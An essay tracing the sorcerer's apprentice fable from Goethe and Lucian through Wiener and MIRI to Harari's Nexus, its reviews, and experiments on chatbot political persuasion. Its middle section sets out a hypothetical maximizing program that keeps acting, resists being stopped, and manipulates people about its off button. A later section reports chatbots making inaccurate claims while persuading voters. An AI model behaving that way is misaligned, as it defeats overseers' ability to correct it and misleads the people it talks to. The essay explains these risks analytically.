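# Yuval Noah Harari's "Never summon a power you can't control" and the Sorcerer's Apprentice

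## Goethe's poem and its use as a warning about machines before Harari

Yuval Noah Harari is an Israeli historian at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, best known for *Sapiens*, a history of humankind. His books have sold more than 50 million copies, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Yuval Noah Harari*. In August 2024, a month before his book *Nexus* came out, the Guardian published a long extract from it under the headline "Never summon a power you can't control". Harari uses the old story of the sorcerer's apprentice as a warning about artificial intelligence, and he was far from the first to apply it to machines.

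### The ballad

Johann Wolfgang von Goethe wrote his version of the story, *Der Zauberlehrling* ("The Sorcerer's Apprentice"), in 1797, during the few months when he and Friedrich Schiller produced many of their best-known ballads. The apprentice speaks all but the last of its 14 stanzas. The old sorcerer has gone out, and the apprentice, who remembers his words and actions, decides that the spirits will obey him for once. He orders an old broom to dress in rags, stand on two legs, grow a head and fetch water for a bath. The broom runs to the river and back, and by the second trip the basin is brimming. The apprentice tells it to stop, but then realizes he has forgotten the word that turns it back into a broom.

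The apprentice tries to grab the broom and curses it as a creature from hell. When water is running over every threshold, he splits the broom in two with a hatchet and thinks for a moment that he can breathe again. Then both halves stand up and go on carrying water. With the hall and the stairs awash, he shouts for his master. When the master appears, the apprentice speaks the lines that German speakers still quote about anyone who has called in help and cannot send it away: *Die ich rief, die Geister, / Werd ich nun nicht los*. Richard Stokes translates them as "The spirits I summoned – I can't get rid of them."

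The master stops the brooms in six short lines. He gives the command, *In die Ecke, / Besen, Besen! / Seids gewesen* ("Into the corner, Brooms! Brooms – Have done!"), and then the reason, *Denn als Geister / Ruft euch nur, zu seinem Zwecke, / Erst hervor der alte Meister*. Stokes translates the reason as "Only your old master can call you forth as spirits", which leaves out *zu seinem Zwecke*, "for his purpose". The phrase matters a little because it shows that the master calls up spirits when he has a use for them. He does not give up magic or burn the broom, and in Goethe's poem he does not even scold the boy. Presumably he will call up spirits again.

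In the poem, summoning spirits is safe only for someone who knows both the words that start them and the words that stop them. That fits the advice never to summon a power you can't control, but it isn't an argument against powerful things in general. Anyone who uses the fable against a technology must also claim that nobody knows how to control it, or that those who do won't be there to stop it.

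The oldest known version already leans that way. Lucian, in *The Works of Lucian of Samosata*, has an old man named Eucrates tell the story as something that happened to him in Egypt (Lucian, a satirist, wrote it around AD 150). Eucrates is travelling with a magician, Pancrates, who brings brooms and pestles to life to do the chores but refuses to teach him how. Eucrates hides in a dark corner, overhears the three syllables of the spell and sets a pestle to carrying water. He never forgets the stopping word, because he never had it. Pancrates turns the water-carriers back into wood and then walks out of his life. Decades later one of the guests asks Eucrates whether he can still do the trick. Yes, he replies, but only half of it, so the house would flood. The knowledge stays permanently incomplete and there is nobody left to call. (Lucian's own target was credulity. Eucrates is one of a roomful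 of respectable old men telling each other tall tales, and the narrator leaves in disgust.)

Most people now know the story from Walt Disney's *Fantasia* (1940), in which Mickey Mouse plays the apprentice to Paul Dukas's 1897 music based on Goethe's poem. Mickey hacks the broom into many more pieces than Goethe's apprentice does, and every splinter becomes a new broom, so trying to stop the broom does far more damage than the original order. Disney's sorcerer is also angry, which makes the film more of a lesson in obedience than the poem is.

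### A sorcerer who loses control

Half a century after Goethe's poem, Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels, in *Manifesto of the Communist Party* (1848), compared modern bourgeois society, which had conjured up enormous means of production, to a sorcerer "no longer able to control the powers of the nether world". Their comparison has no apprentice, and they do not name Goethe. The Charnel-House's *Capitalism and bourgeoisie* (2015), a blog essay on the passage, treats it as an implicit allusion to the poem and refers to the critic Marshall Berman, who wrote about the line at length in 1982.

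Marx and Engels had the commercial crisis in mind. Every few years, they wrote, industry produced more than the market could absorb, and this overproduction left society as short of the means of life as a famine would. In their account, the factory owners are not beginners like the apprentice but the most capable producers in history, and the trouble comes from the combined effect of their actions, which none of them directs. The owners' remedies work rather like the apprentice's hatchet. They destroy some of the productive forces, conquer new markets and exploit the old ones harder, and each of these, they argued, prepares a bigger crisis and leaves fewer means of preventing it.

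This changes the fable, because Goethe's apprentice can call on a master who knows how to stop the flood, while a whole society has no such person to call. One can accept that point and still reject the economics of Marx and Engels, who expected the crises to help end bourgeois society, which has survived.

### Wiener and the speed of machines

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied the fable to computers. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, and he lectured on its consequences in Chicago in December 1959. *Science* printed an adapted text the following May, titled *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). In it, Wiener argued against the assumption that nothing comes out of a machine except what people have put into it, and that people can therefore always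 step in and change its course.

Wiener's counterexample was a program that played checkers. A simple checkers program gives numerical weights to factors such as pieces gained or lost and freedom of movement, adds them up for each possible move, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also pauses from time to time to review its past games, works out which weights would have fitted best with winning, and uses those from then on. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such programs clearly outplayed their programmers, although they were still clumsy in the endgame. The programmer had chosen the factors but had not thought of the resulting strategy, and could not necessarily follow it.

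Wiener granted that people can probably make sense of anything they build sooner or later, but he worried that they would do so too late. If a machine works much faster than its operators think, they may understand what it did only after it has finished, when their criticism is correct but useless. He compared this to a car that hits a wall before its driver realizes it is time to brake.

The comparison rests on the general point that controlling something requires both a means of acting on it and timely information that you should act. Wiener's medical example was ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles and motor nerves may be unable to stand because no signals come back about the position of the legs. An off switch is similarly inadequate if the operator doesn't learn in time that it should be used. Wiener then brought in the sorcerer's apprentice and added to the story that if the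 boy had had to look up the counter-spell in his master's books, he might have drowned before he found the page.

The fable does not quite fit the argument, since Goethe's apprentice knows almost at once that the broom has to stop. Wiener's next example fits better. The owner of an automatic bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity. He can switch it off on any day he likes. But he may go bankrupt, sitting on a huge stock of bottles that nobody will buy, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The apprentice knows that he must stop the broom and doesn't know how. The factory owner knows how, and doesn't know that he must. (The unsold bottles are also a small private version of the crisis that Marx and Engels described.)

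The factory's second fault is that it does exactly what its owner asked for. Wiener grouped the sorcerer's apprentice with other tales in which magic grants requests literally, including W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw". In that story, a man uses a talisman to wish for £200. Soon afterwards, an official from the factory where his son works tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. Wiener thought something similar could happen to the military. A machine that learned strategy from war games would learn to win by the rules of the game, and if those rules did not match what the country wanted, it might win on points while destroying the nation.

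From this Wiener concluded, in a sentence AI researchers still repeat, that if we use a machine we cannot effectively interfere with once it has started, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Either a badly stated order or a fast machine would be tolerable alone, but together they leave no time for anyone to notice the result and correct it. Wiener also doubted that simply being in charge would help. People want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, he wrote, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", which implies that Goethe's master would have less secure control over more capable brooms.

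### The broom with a score

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make very capable AI do what its operators intend, later turned Wiener's argument about purposes into a small mathematical example, with Disney's broom as the machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, used the example in a Stanford talk, *AI Alignment*. Nate Soares, then its executive director, developed it in a talk at Google, *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* (2017). In the Nautilus interview *Scary AI Is More Fantasia Than Terminator*, Soares called Mickey's broom a much better illustration of AI going wrong than the killer robots of the *Terminator* films.

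Suppose Mickey writes a program for the broom. An outcome scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, and the program looks for an action with a high expected score. This looks like about the most modest goal one could set, because overfilling the cauldron earns nothing extra.

The broom keeps pouring because it maximizes its expected score. With only these two outcomes, that score is the probability that the cauldron is full. Suppose the probability is 99% after the broom has poured for a while. One more bucket would guard against a slow leak, or against the chance that "full" means slightly above the brim, and would raise the probability to 99.5%. The expected score would rise from 0.99 to 0.995, so the broom pours. The same holds at 99.9%, the figure Soares used, and at every step after that, because the probability never quite reaches 100%.

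Mickey's own score would include other things, and Soares listed some of them, including minus 10 for a flooded workshop and minus a million if someone gets killed. Suppose the extra bucket brings a 10% risk of a flood. Counting only that risk, the bucket is worth 0.005 minus 10 × 0.1 to Mickey, a loss of almost a full point, which is about what the whole cauldron was worth. He would want the bucket only if it raised the risk of a flood by less than one in 2,000. The broom's score doesn't count floods, so the broom gains from the bucket whatever the risk.

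Mickey made two separate mistakes, and fixing one would not fix the other. He left things out of the score, and he told the broom to make the score as high as possible. A broom designed to stop at 99% of the maximum score would have put the bucket down, even with the incomplete score. But Soares said that telling a machine in exact terms not to try too hard was an open research problem.

The same arithmetic applies when the apprentice takes a hatchet to the broom. A broom in pieces can't fill a cauldron, so a program that can predict being stopped will calculate a higher expected score if it prevents this. Yudkowsky read the crowd of brooms in *Fantasia* as backups that the first broom built to make sure the job got done, though in the film Mickey makes them himself with the axe. The obvious fix is to add an off button and award a score of 1 for shutting down when someone presses it. But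 if shutting down is an easier way to score than filling the cauldron, the program can raise its expected score by getting someone to press the button. If filling the cauldron is easier, it can do so by keeping people away from the button. If the scores are adjusted to make both options exactly equal, the program acts as if nobody will ever press the button and has no reason to keep it connected. Soares knew of no method that avoided all of these failures at once.

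The broom follows its instructions too effectively and never rebels against them. Soares was emphatic about this, and called the idea of a machine breaking free of its own code confused. The argument is a deduction about one design, a program that searches for the action with the highest expected score, and Yudkowsky himself remarked that reasoning from a cartoon is a fallacy. It is an empirical question how closely the AI systems that companies train resemble that design.

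### Competence, speed and goals

People who cite the fable can therefore mean different things by it and propose different remedies. For Goethe the problem is incompetence, so the remedy is to learn the whole spell first or leave magic to people who have. For a technology, that would mean training, testing and perhaps licences. Marx and Engels object that skilled people can also lose control when what they have started is too large for any one of them to manage.

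Wiener's concern about speed applies even if everyone involved is an expert. Someone needs to know the word that stops the broom before it starts, and they need to be warned while the word can still help.

A badly specified goal is a worse problem for the master than either of these. He can be skilled and alert and still lose his workshop to a broom that is doing what he told it to. In Goethe's poem, a word from the master puts everything right because the broom has no incentive to resist. Soares's broom would have to be built so that a command could still stop it, and in 2017 Soares did not know how to do that.

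## What Harari wrote in 2024: the wording and the argument

The Guardian's headline, "Never summon a power you can't control", is close to a sentence in the prologue of Harari's *Nexus*. Harari retells Goethe's poem in a paragraph and then states its lesson: "never summon powers you cannot control". Nathan Gardels, who edits the magazine Noema, quotes the sentence in those words in *Hollywood Miscasts AI As The Terminator*, as does Frank Robinson in *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, a 2026 review. *Uncontrollable Power*, getAbstract's summary of the book, adds the word "that", giving "Never summon powers that you cannot control".

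Goethe wrote none of these. The nearest line in the poem is the apprentice's cry that he can't get rid of the spirits he called, which is a complaint, not a rule. In Harari's version, the sorcerer also leaves the boy some chores, including fetching water. That is closer to Disney than to Goethe, whose apprentice acts on a whim. The chores make the broom a labour-saving device, which suits a book about technology.

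The plural "powers" also matters, because Harari has more than AI in mind. In his next paragraph, he writes that humans have already ignored the warning by upsetting the climate and summoning "billions of enchanted brooms, drones, chatbots and other algorithmic spirits". He then asks what to do about it, and answers that the fable is no help. Someone who knows only the headline therefore won't know that Harari finds its moral inadequate.

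### The warnings of 2023

Harari had used the verb "summon" about AI 18 months before the book came out. In March 2023, ten days after OpenAI released GPT-4, he and the founders of the Center for Humane Technology, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, published a New York Times essay titled *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023). They wrote, "We have summoned an alien intelligence". They argued that laws, money, religions and nations are all made of language, so a machine that masters language can manipulate any of them. They also argued that democracy is a conversation, and that it fails when people can no longer trust the language they hold it in.

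The Economist printed a longer version of the case in April 2023, *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*, which already contained two proposals. Econlib, an economics site, quotes Harari's call for an equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration, so that companies would have to make AI tools safe before releasing them, as drug companies must test medicines. MindBlog (2023) reproduces the ending, where he asks for a law requiring AI to disclose that it is AI. He wrote that if he cannot tell whether he is talking to a human, that is the end of democracy.

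In September 2023, Harari told the CogX festival in London that AI was "the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself" (Taylor, 2023, *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*). A year later, in *Nexus*, he denied that AI was a tool at all, which improved his wording but hardly changed his claim. He also said at CogX that people can't simply stop developing technology, and that they don't have to deploy what they develop. This is a much weaker demand than never summoning a power they can't control.

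### The argument in six steps

*Nexus* is a long book and the fable takes up very little of it. The argument around the fable runs roughly as follows.

1. **Human power comes from large networks of cooperation.** No individual has much of it. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Gardels, Harari gave the example of a brilliant physicist who wants to build an atom bomb. She can't do it alone. She needs people to mine the uranium and build the reactor, and farmers to feed everyone involved.

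2. **Shared stories hold these networks together, and the stories need not be true.** Nobody knows what Jesus looked like, Harari told Gardels, yet artists have made billions of portraits of him, and his story has united people for nearly 2,000 years. Fiction even has an advantage. Truth takes work to find, and it is often complicated and painful, while a story can be as simple and flattering as its author likes. That is why, in his view, the people who understand physics usually take orders from the people who understand ideology.

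3. **People therefore misuse power mainly because of bad information, and less because of bad character.** Most Germans in 1933 were not psychopaths, Harari writes, so their psychology doesn't explain why they voted for Hitler. (About 44% of voters chose the Nazis that March.) Kind and intelligent people will still make terrible decisions if their network gives them delusions to work with.

4. **AI is the first technology that can make decisions and create new ideas by itself.** A bomb does not choose its target. Computers, by contrast, already help decide who gets a mortgage or a job, and who goes to prison.

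5. **Democracy may lose its ability to correct itself.** Harari describes a democracy as a network in which many people and organisations make decisions separately, and in which elections, courts and a free press can find and repair mistakes at the centre. He calls these self-correcting mechanisms. They need citizens who can understand a decision well enough to contest it. That is hard if a bank's algorithm refuses a loan after weighing thousands of details, which in one of his examples include how full the applicant's phone battery was. Citizens also have to argue with one another, and they can't do that properly if many of the voices are bots.

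6. **Control of data and AI may divide the world.** Harari calls the division the Silicon Curtain, and he means two different things by it. It could separate rival blocs of countries, as the Iron Curtain did, or it could separate all humans from the AI systems that run their lives. He also warns of "data colonialism", which Robinson compares to the way railways and steamships gave industrial countries their empires. A rich country might collect health data from a poor one, for example, use it to train an AI doctor, and sell the doctor back.

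Harari expects many people to object to the third step because more information usually helps. He calls this "the naive view of information", and imagines Google replying to Goethe that one apprentice with a stolen spell causes a flood, but millions of apprentices with free access to every spell book will learn to use brooms wisely. He concedes that this view is often right, using Goethe's own family as evidence. Of 12 children over two generations (Goethe, his six siblings and his own five children), three reached adulthood. By 2020, 95.6% of children worldwide lived past 15, which Harari credits to the collection and sharing of medical data. His counterexamples are climate change and nuclear weapons, where governments have all the information they need but don't change course.

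Besides the amount of information, the two sides of that comparison differ in how easily errors are caught. Medicine has journals and trials that catch errors, and a treatment that doesn't work leaves sick patients behind as evidence. Harari himself told Gardels that truth loses to fiction unless societies pay for institutions that look for it. On that view, the fall in child mortality owes as much to those institutions as to the data.

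A more awkward problem is that if false stories hold large networks together, an institution that keeps exposing them might weaken the network. Harari accepts this. He says strong self-correction can destabilise a society, and that the Catholic Church has perhaps been the most successful institution in history partly because its self-correction was weak. So he can't recommend self-correcting mechanisms by claiming that they always make a society stronger. He has to argue instead that uncorrected errors have become too dangerous to live with. He does so in the Noema interview, where he says a state that puts one AI at its centre will sooner or later make a terrible mistake that nobody will be able to correct.

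The history and the claim about AI are also independent, so a reader might think Harari is quite wrong about religion or Nazism and still worry about machines that make decisions. The history adds the idea that an AI would get its power from the institutions people connect it to. Harari compared AI to a top corporate lawyer, who would be helpless on the savannah but, inside the American legal system, is stronger than any lion. Gardels reports that this is why Harari finds *The Terminator* misleading. Harari expects "AI bureaucrats" inside banks, armies and hospitals rather than a robot uprising.

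### Tool, agent, alien

For Harari, humans always decide how a tool is used. People invented the printing press, for example, and then chose what to print. An agent can make decisions and produce new ideas by itself. He adds that "AI" should stand for "alien intelligence", in the sense that it processes information and reaches decisions in a fundamentally different way from humans.

"Agent" and "alien" raise different worries. A human official is also an agent and may make a decision in your place, but you can ask for her reasons and expect to understand them. A machine that reasons in an alien way could baffle people even if it only gave advice. Harari's fear for democracy depends on both properties, because it concerns decisions that people neither make nor understand.

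The line between tool and agent is less firm than he makes it sound. In the Noema interview, he described a dispute about Israel's use of AI to find bombing targets in Gaza. One camp says soldiers mostly bombed what the software picked, with very little checking. The other says analysts reviewed all the relevant data before anyone fired. He told Gardels that he didn't know which camp to believe and that practice had probably varied during the war. By his definitions, the same program would be an agent in the first account and a tool in the second. If so, whether a program is an agent depends partly on how much people check its choices.

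Harari also told Gardels that AI is unpredictable by definition: "If you can anticipate everything they will do, then it is not AI." He doesn't call for forbidding AI altogether, though this definition and his rule against summoning what you can't control seem to lead there. They don't, because you can control something without being able to predict everything it will do. Parents and employers can't anticipate everything a child or an employee will do, so they watch what happens and step in, which was also Wiener's point about timely information.

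### What *Nexus* proposes

Most of Harari's remedies would help people notice when AI goes wrong and do something about it, but they would not make AI predictable.

His best-known proposal is a ban on bots that pose as humans, a stronger form of the 2023 disclosure rule. An AI could still write, argue and give medical advice, as long as people knew it was an AI. Harari also proposed the ban in his CogX talk, where he called for a tax on large AI investments to pay for regulation and opposed giving bots freedom of speech. In *Nexus*, he also wants social media companies to reveal how their algorithms choose what people see.

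For governments and companies that collect data on citizens, he sets out four principles:

- Anyone who collects information about people should use it to help them and not to manipulate them, as one expects of a doctor.
- Health, police and insurance records should stay in separate databases, even if merging them would be more efficient.
- If the state and companies watch citizens more closely, citizens must be able to watch them more closely too.
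- The system should leave people room to change, so that an algorithm's prediction about them does not settle their future.

He also wants developers to train AI to doubt itself, and he wants standing institutions that can respond to dangers nobody has thought of yet. He hopes for some global rules too, and points out that countries that are bitter rivals still agree on the rules of football when they play in the World Cup. But he doesn't say how rivals would reach an agreement on AI or what would stop them from cheating.

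The ban on fake humans protects public debate but does nothing for someone whose bank has refused her a loan. She needs an explanation, or an official with the power to overrule the software. Harari has little faith in off switches, and none of the proposals is one. When Gardels asked whether companies could shut down a dangerous AI, he replied that this would work only on a very small scale. A company might shut down one faulty model, but nobody could shut down every army, school and hospital that had come to rely on AI, just as the coal and oil companies of a century ago could not have stopped the Industrial Revolution. If he is right, the remedies have to be in place before society depends on AI. The New York Times essay made much the same point in 2023.

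### His quarrel with the fable

*Nexus* pairs the apprentice with Phaethon, the boy in Greek myth who insists on driving the chariot of his father, the sun god. Phaethon loses control of the horses and scorches the earth until Zeus kills him with a thunderbolt. Harari thinks both stories mislead in the same two ways.

Harari writes that in both the Phaethon myth and Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a single human gains enormous power, and hubris and greed then corrupt him. The stories therefore blame individual psychology for the abuse of power. Harari instead blames the networks through which people cooperate. He argues that power never comes from one person's initiative, so one person's vanity can't be the main reason that people abuse it.

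Both stories also end with a rescue, by the master in one and by Zeus in the other. Harari calls the advice to wait for some god or sorcerer "extremely dangerous" because it lets people avoid responsibility. He says populists give the same advice when they tell voters to distrust courts, scientists and newspapers and put their faith in a single leader. He adds that gods and sorcerers are human inventions too, like chariots and algorithms. He considers religion the first case of people summoning powerful spirits with unintended consequences, long before the steam engine.

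Harari's complaint about blame fits Phaethon, who wants to prove that he is the son of a god, better than it fits Goethe's apprentice. The apprentice is vain, but he only wants water for a bath, and it is hard to find any greed in him. He gets into trouble because he lacks the word that stops the broom. Harari's complaint about the rescuer is stronger, although the versions by Lucian and by Marx and Engels already leave nobody to call for help. Gardels keeps Harari's correction when he retells the story, warning that no magician will fix things this time.

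Harari's argument has no master sorcerer, and he would give that role to institutions. They are a reasonable substitute for a leader who claims to be infallible, but a less obvious one for someone who knows the counter-spell, since a court or a newspaper can discover that the workshop is flooding without knowing how to stop the broom.

### A broom that only obeys

The fable has another problem, which Harari doesn't raise. He uses it to introduce a technology that makes its own decisions, but the broom makes none. The broom isn't quite a tool in his sense either, because after the first few minutes no human decides what it does. Wiener and Soares used the fable to illustrate a badly specified command, which it does well, but it is a poor illustration of a machine that chooses for itself.

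Harari could reply with his account of social media. Companies told their algorithms to increase engagement, the time and attention that people give to a site. The algorithms did this by promoting hatred, fear and greed, which kept people looking. Harari told Gardels that nobody at Facebook or YouTube had instructed them to spread hatred, and he called this a first taste of what happens when people release an agent into the world. In this example, the algorithms chose how to reach a goal that humans had set. If that is enough to make something an agent, then a bad command and a decision-making machine can be parts of the same explanation. A vague order does much more damage when the servant can search through thousands of ways to carry it out, and pick one its master never imagined, than when the servant knows only one way.

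He could also say that he never claimed the broom was an agent. Harari writes that trusting algorithms to make wise decisions is "a much bigger gamble than trusting an enchanted broom to fetch water". On this reading, if people can lose control of a broom that only repeats an order, they should expect more trouble from something that can plan. Robinson reads the book similarly. He calls the poem a guiding metaphor and connects it to the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI to pursue what people actually want. His example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary program that fills the world with paper clips because someone told it to make as many as possible. Robinson also notes that Harari is uneasy about the word "goal", since a program like GPT-4 has no desires. So an agent in Harari's sense, like the broom, doesn't need to want anything.

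The reply works, but it narrows Harari's claim. On this account people still set the goals, and the danger is that they set them carelessly and hand them to something very good at finding ways to reach them. Harari made a larger claim when he told Gardels that AI will start to decide which books to print and which cities to bomb, and eventually which new AIs to develop. The broom never chooses its own goal, so the larger claim needs evidence from actual machines.

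## The reception, and the dispute over the threat to democracy

*How “Move 37” Revealed The Perils Of AI* (2024), published by the clean-energy site CleanTechnica on 27 August, relayed Harari's warning three days after the Guardian ran the extract. Reviewers of the whole book, which came out in September, found more to dispute.

Reviewers disagreed about which half of *Nexus* was worth reading. In his New York Times review, *Yuval Noah Harari's 'Nexus' explores AI risks and offers policy solutions* (2024), Dennis Duncan compared the historical half to a flight beside a well-read passenger who has drunk too much coffee and has a Theory of Everything. But he called the half about AI "a useful, well-informed primer", thought parts of the book wise and bold, and mainly wished that Harari had been briefer. The Week quotes Michael Marshall of New Scientist, who liked the history of how institutions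 put together their holy books but learned nothing new from the fears about AI, and The Economist, which found Harari's approach to information "strikingly original". Manik Konch's *Review of “Nexus”* (2025), in the journal AI & Society, called the book "timely and incisive". By contrast, the New Zealand Listener's *Yuval Noah Harari’s Nexus is poorly reasoned, pompous, deliberately provocative blather* (2024) ranked it among the worst of the many books on whether AI threatens humanity.

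### Bad news and countermeasures

*The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari*, a review in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, accuses Harari of picking out bad news and extrapolating from it as if nobody would ever take countermeasures. The reviewer's example is Bostrom's paper-clip program, which Harari takes seriously. The reviewer objects that nobody designs a product with a single goal and releases it untested, and that self-driving cars don't shoot off in a straight line at top speed.

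Harari's book contains a good reply, which Duncan picked out. Email spam used to clog inboxes and waste millions of hours a day, but by 2015 Google was claiming that Gmail blocked 99.9% of it. Harari concludes that big technology companies can usually design better algorithms when they are determined to. So he knows about countermeasures and doesn't treat disaster as inevitable.

The spam example somewhat weakens Harari's argument, though. If companies can usually fix an algorithm when they want to, one that keeps doing harm suggests that nobody in charge wanted to fix it badly enough. James Ball (2024) makes this complaint about Myanmar in his Spectator review, *Is now the most exciting point in human history?* Harari treats the spread of hatred on Facebook before the massacres of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, as a turning point because, in his view, a non-human intelligence took part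 in mass slaughter. Ball answers that people at Facebook decided not to change the recommendation engine and not to hire enough moderators. He adds that experts generally give Facebook a smaller role than Harari does. A reviewer in The Jerusalem Post similarly saw the greedy people who use AI as the core problem.

Ball is right about the blame, but Harari can accept that and keep most of his argument. The algorithm spread hatred although no manager chose that, and the managers failed to stop it. This also weakens Reason's point about testing. A car that drives into a wall fails its first test, but a news feed that slowly makes a country angrier may pass every test its owner runs if the owner is measuring engagement.

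### A loose theory and some omissions

Duncan objected mainly to the theory of information in the first half, which says that dictatorships try to control data while democracies let citizens test and correct it. He found the first half obvious and too open to counterexamples to be useful. Other reviewers supplied counterexamples. Reason's reviewer cited Julius Caesar, who spent nine years fighting in Gaul and kept himself in the public mind by rushing his *Commentaries* back to Rome. On that account, good communications helped to bring down the Roman Republic. Ball criticized Harari's definition of information. Harari says that any object can be information and that information always connects, so a piece of string tied between two glasses would seem to qualify.

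Harari could answer that hardly anyone in Rome was able to check what Caesar wrote about Gaul, so the Republic had plenty of information and too little correction. He could also say that he is mostly denying the naive view of information he described to Gardels. A denial needs only good examples. In *AI futures*, a sympathetic reading, Brian Martin (2026) singles out the European witch hunts, in which the printing press spread imaginary threats faster than anyone could refute them. But a denial doesn't predict much. If fast communication can either sustain a republic or wreck it, knowing that AI makes communication faster isn't enough to predict which will happen.

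Robyn Arianrhod, in Australian Book Review's *Out of the loop* (2024), was more interested in what Harari leaves out. He says little about mathematics, technical breakthroughs in understanding AI or new proposals for guardrails, and he does not link the dangers of AI to neoliberalism. She excused the missing mathematics because a popular historian has to choose a viewpoint. The same excuse works fairly well for neoliberalism, since by her own account Harari does say that a handful of under-regulated corporations hold the power, though he doesn't discuss the economic doctrine that left them under-regulated.

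Harari's fear for democracy rests partly on decisions that no human understands, and that part of it weakens if researchers learn to explain them. But explanations would not solve the problem in one of his examples. In Iran, a facial recognition system spots women without headscarves in private cars and texts them a warning within seconds, before any official could review the case. Everybody involved understands that decision. The women's problem is the law and a machine that enforces it too fast for anyone to show discretion.

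In his Atlantic review, *Yuval Noah Harari's Apocalyptic Vision*, Daniel Immerwahr (2024) granted that Harari shows vividly how AI could turn catastrophic, but asked, in a passage excerpted by Book Marks, whether such a "wide-angle lens" helps anyone see how to avoid it. Harari does make proposals, and Duncan read the second half of the book as an extended policy brief. Reason's reviewer found the proposals oddly muted given the scale of Harari's fears. But the case for banning bots that pose as people does not depend on a history that starts in the Stone Age. The history is more useful as a warning against efficiency. Merging every database and office looks sensible until those at the centre make a mistake, and Harari has centuries of such mistakes to draw on.

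### How far AI can move opinions

Experiments can test another of Reason's objections. Harari thinks that algorithms could exploit people's biases and addictions with superhuman efficiency, and that bots will befriend people to influence them. Reason's reviewer replied that beliefs are generally harder to change than that. The QAnon conspiracy theory, for instance, won over some Americans already inclined to believe in wild conspiracies, but left most people unconvinced.

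The largest test so far counts against Reason. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The models moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month after conversations with one model, GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

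Opinions about presidential candidates are much harder to change. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a bot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the bot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of that increase lasted a month. A similar experiment in Massachusetts, on a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, moved opinion by at least 10 points, presumably because most people had thought less about psychedelics than about Trump. Reason's reviewer is therefore nearly right about the opinions people hold most firmly and wrong about many others. According to Vargiu and Nai, even the shift in support for the candidates is larger than the average effect of political advertising. David Rand, a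 senior researcher on both projects, told Scientific American that the results go against the usual belief that changing people's minds about politics is extremely difficult.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign advertisements more directly, in two experiments with 19,145 participants and seven models. In the first, chatbots raised the share of people who wanted immigrants without legal status to qualify for cheaper in-state college tuition by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. On the minimum wage, chatbots arguing against an increase shifted opinion by 13.6 points, compared with about 6 for an advertisement, an estimate the researchers took from an earlier study. The chatbots also had longer to make their case, since the typical chatbot wrote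 614 words and the videos lasted a minute at most. The researchers measured opinion immediately afterwards, and they report no check on whether the chatbots' claims were true.

The evidence gives less support to Harari's account of how the persuasion works. Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the British experiments, the best instruction was to supply a lot of facts and evidence, which made models 27% more persuasive than telling them to be as persuasive as they could. When Chen and colleagues reused the instruction, however, it helped the Claude and Grok models but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11. A nine-minute conversation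 is also too short for a friendship to form, so Harari could still be right about bots that keep people company for months.

### False claims in private conversations

Many of the models' factual claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims with an AI model and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. They found 81% of all claims more accurate than inaccurate. In an average condition, a model made 5.6 checkable claims per conversation, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate. In the most persuasive conditions it made 22.1, of which 29.7%, or between six and seven, were inaccurate. In the election experiments, bots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries (the United States, Canada and Poland), although the researchers had told every bot to stick to facts.

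The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand told Science News. This is in tension with Harari's claim that fiction has an advantage over truth. Long lists of evidence were persuasive in these conversations, and Vargiu and Nai took some comfort in the idea that civility and facts still matter.

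The comfort is limited, because hardly anyone can check 22 claims in nine minutes. Somebody has to correct the errors later, which is difficult when the conversation is private. Opponents and newspapers can see a false television advertisement and answer it, but a false sentence from a chatbot may reach only one person. This problem supports Harari's worry about self-correcting mechanisms more than his worry about weak minds, since it would affect even sensible voters who respond to evidence.

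It is also a problem for his best-known remedy, a ban on bots that pose as humans. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that participants in the election experiments knew an AI would try to persuade them. It persuaded them anyway, so the ban would have made no difference there. Telling people which side a bot supports might do more. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when they saw it as politically biased. Vargiu and Nai want rules that make developers disclose what they trained a model to do, as well as limits on political outreach.

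### From opinions to signatures

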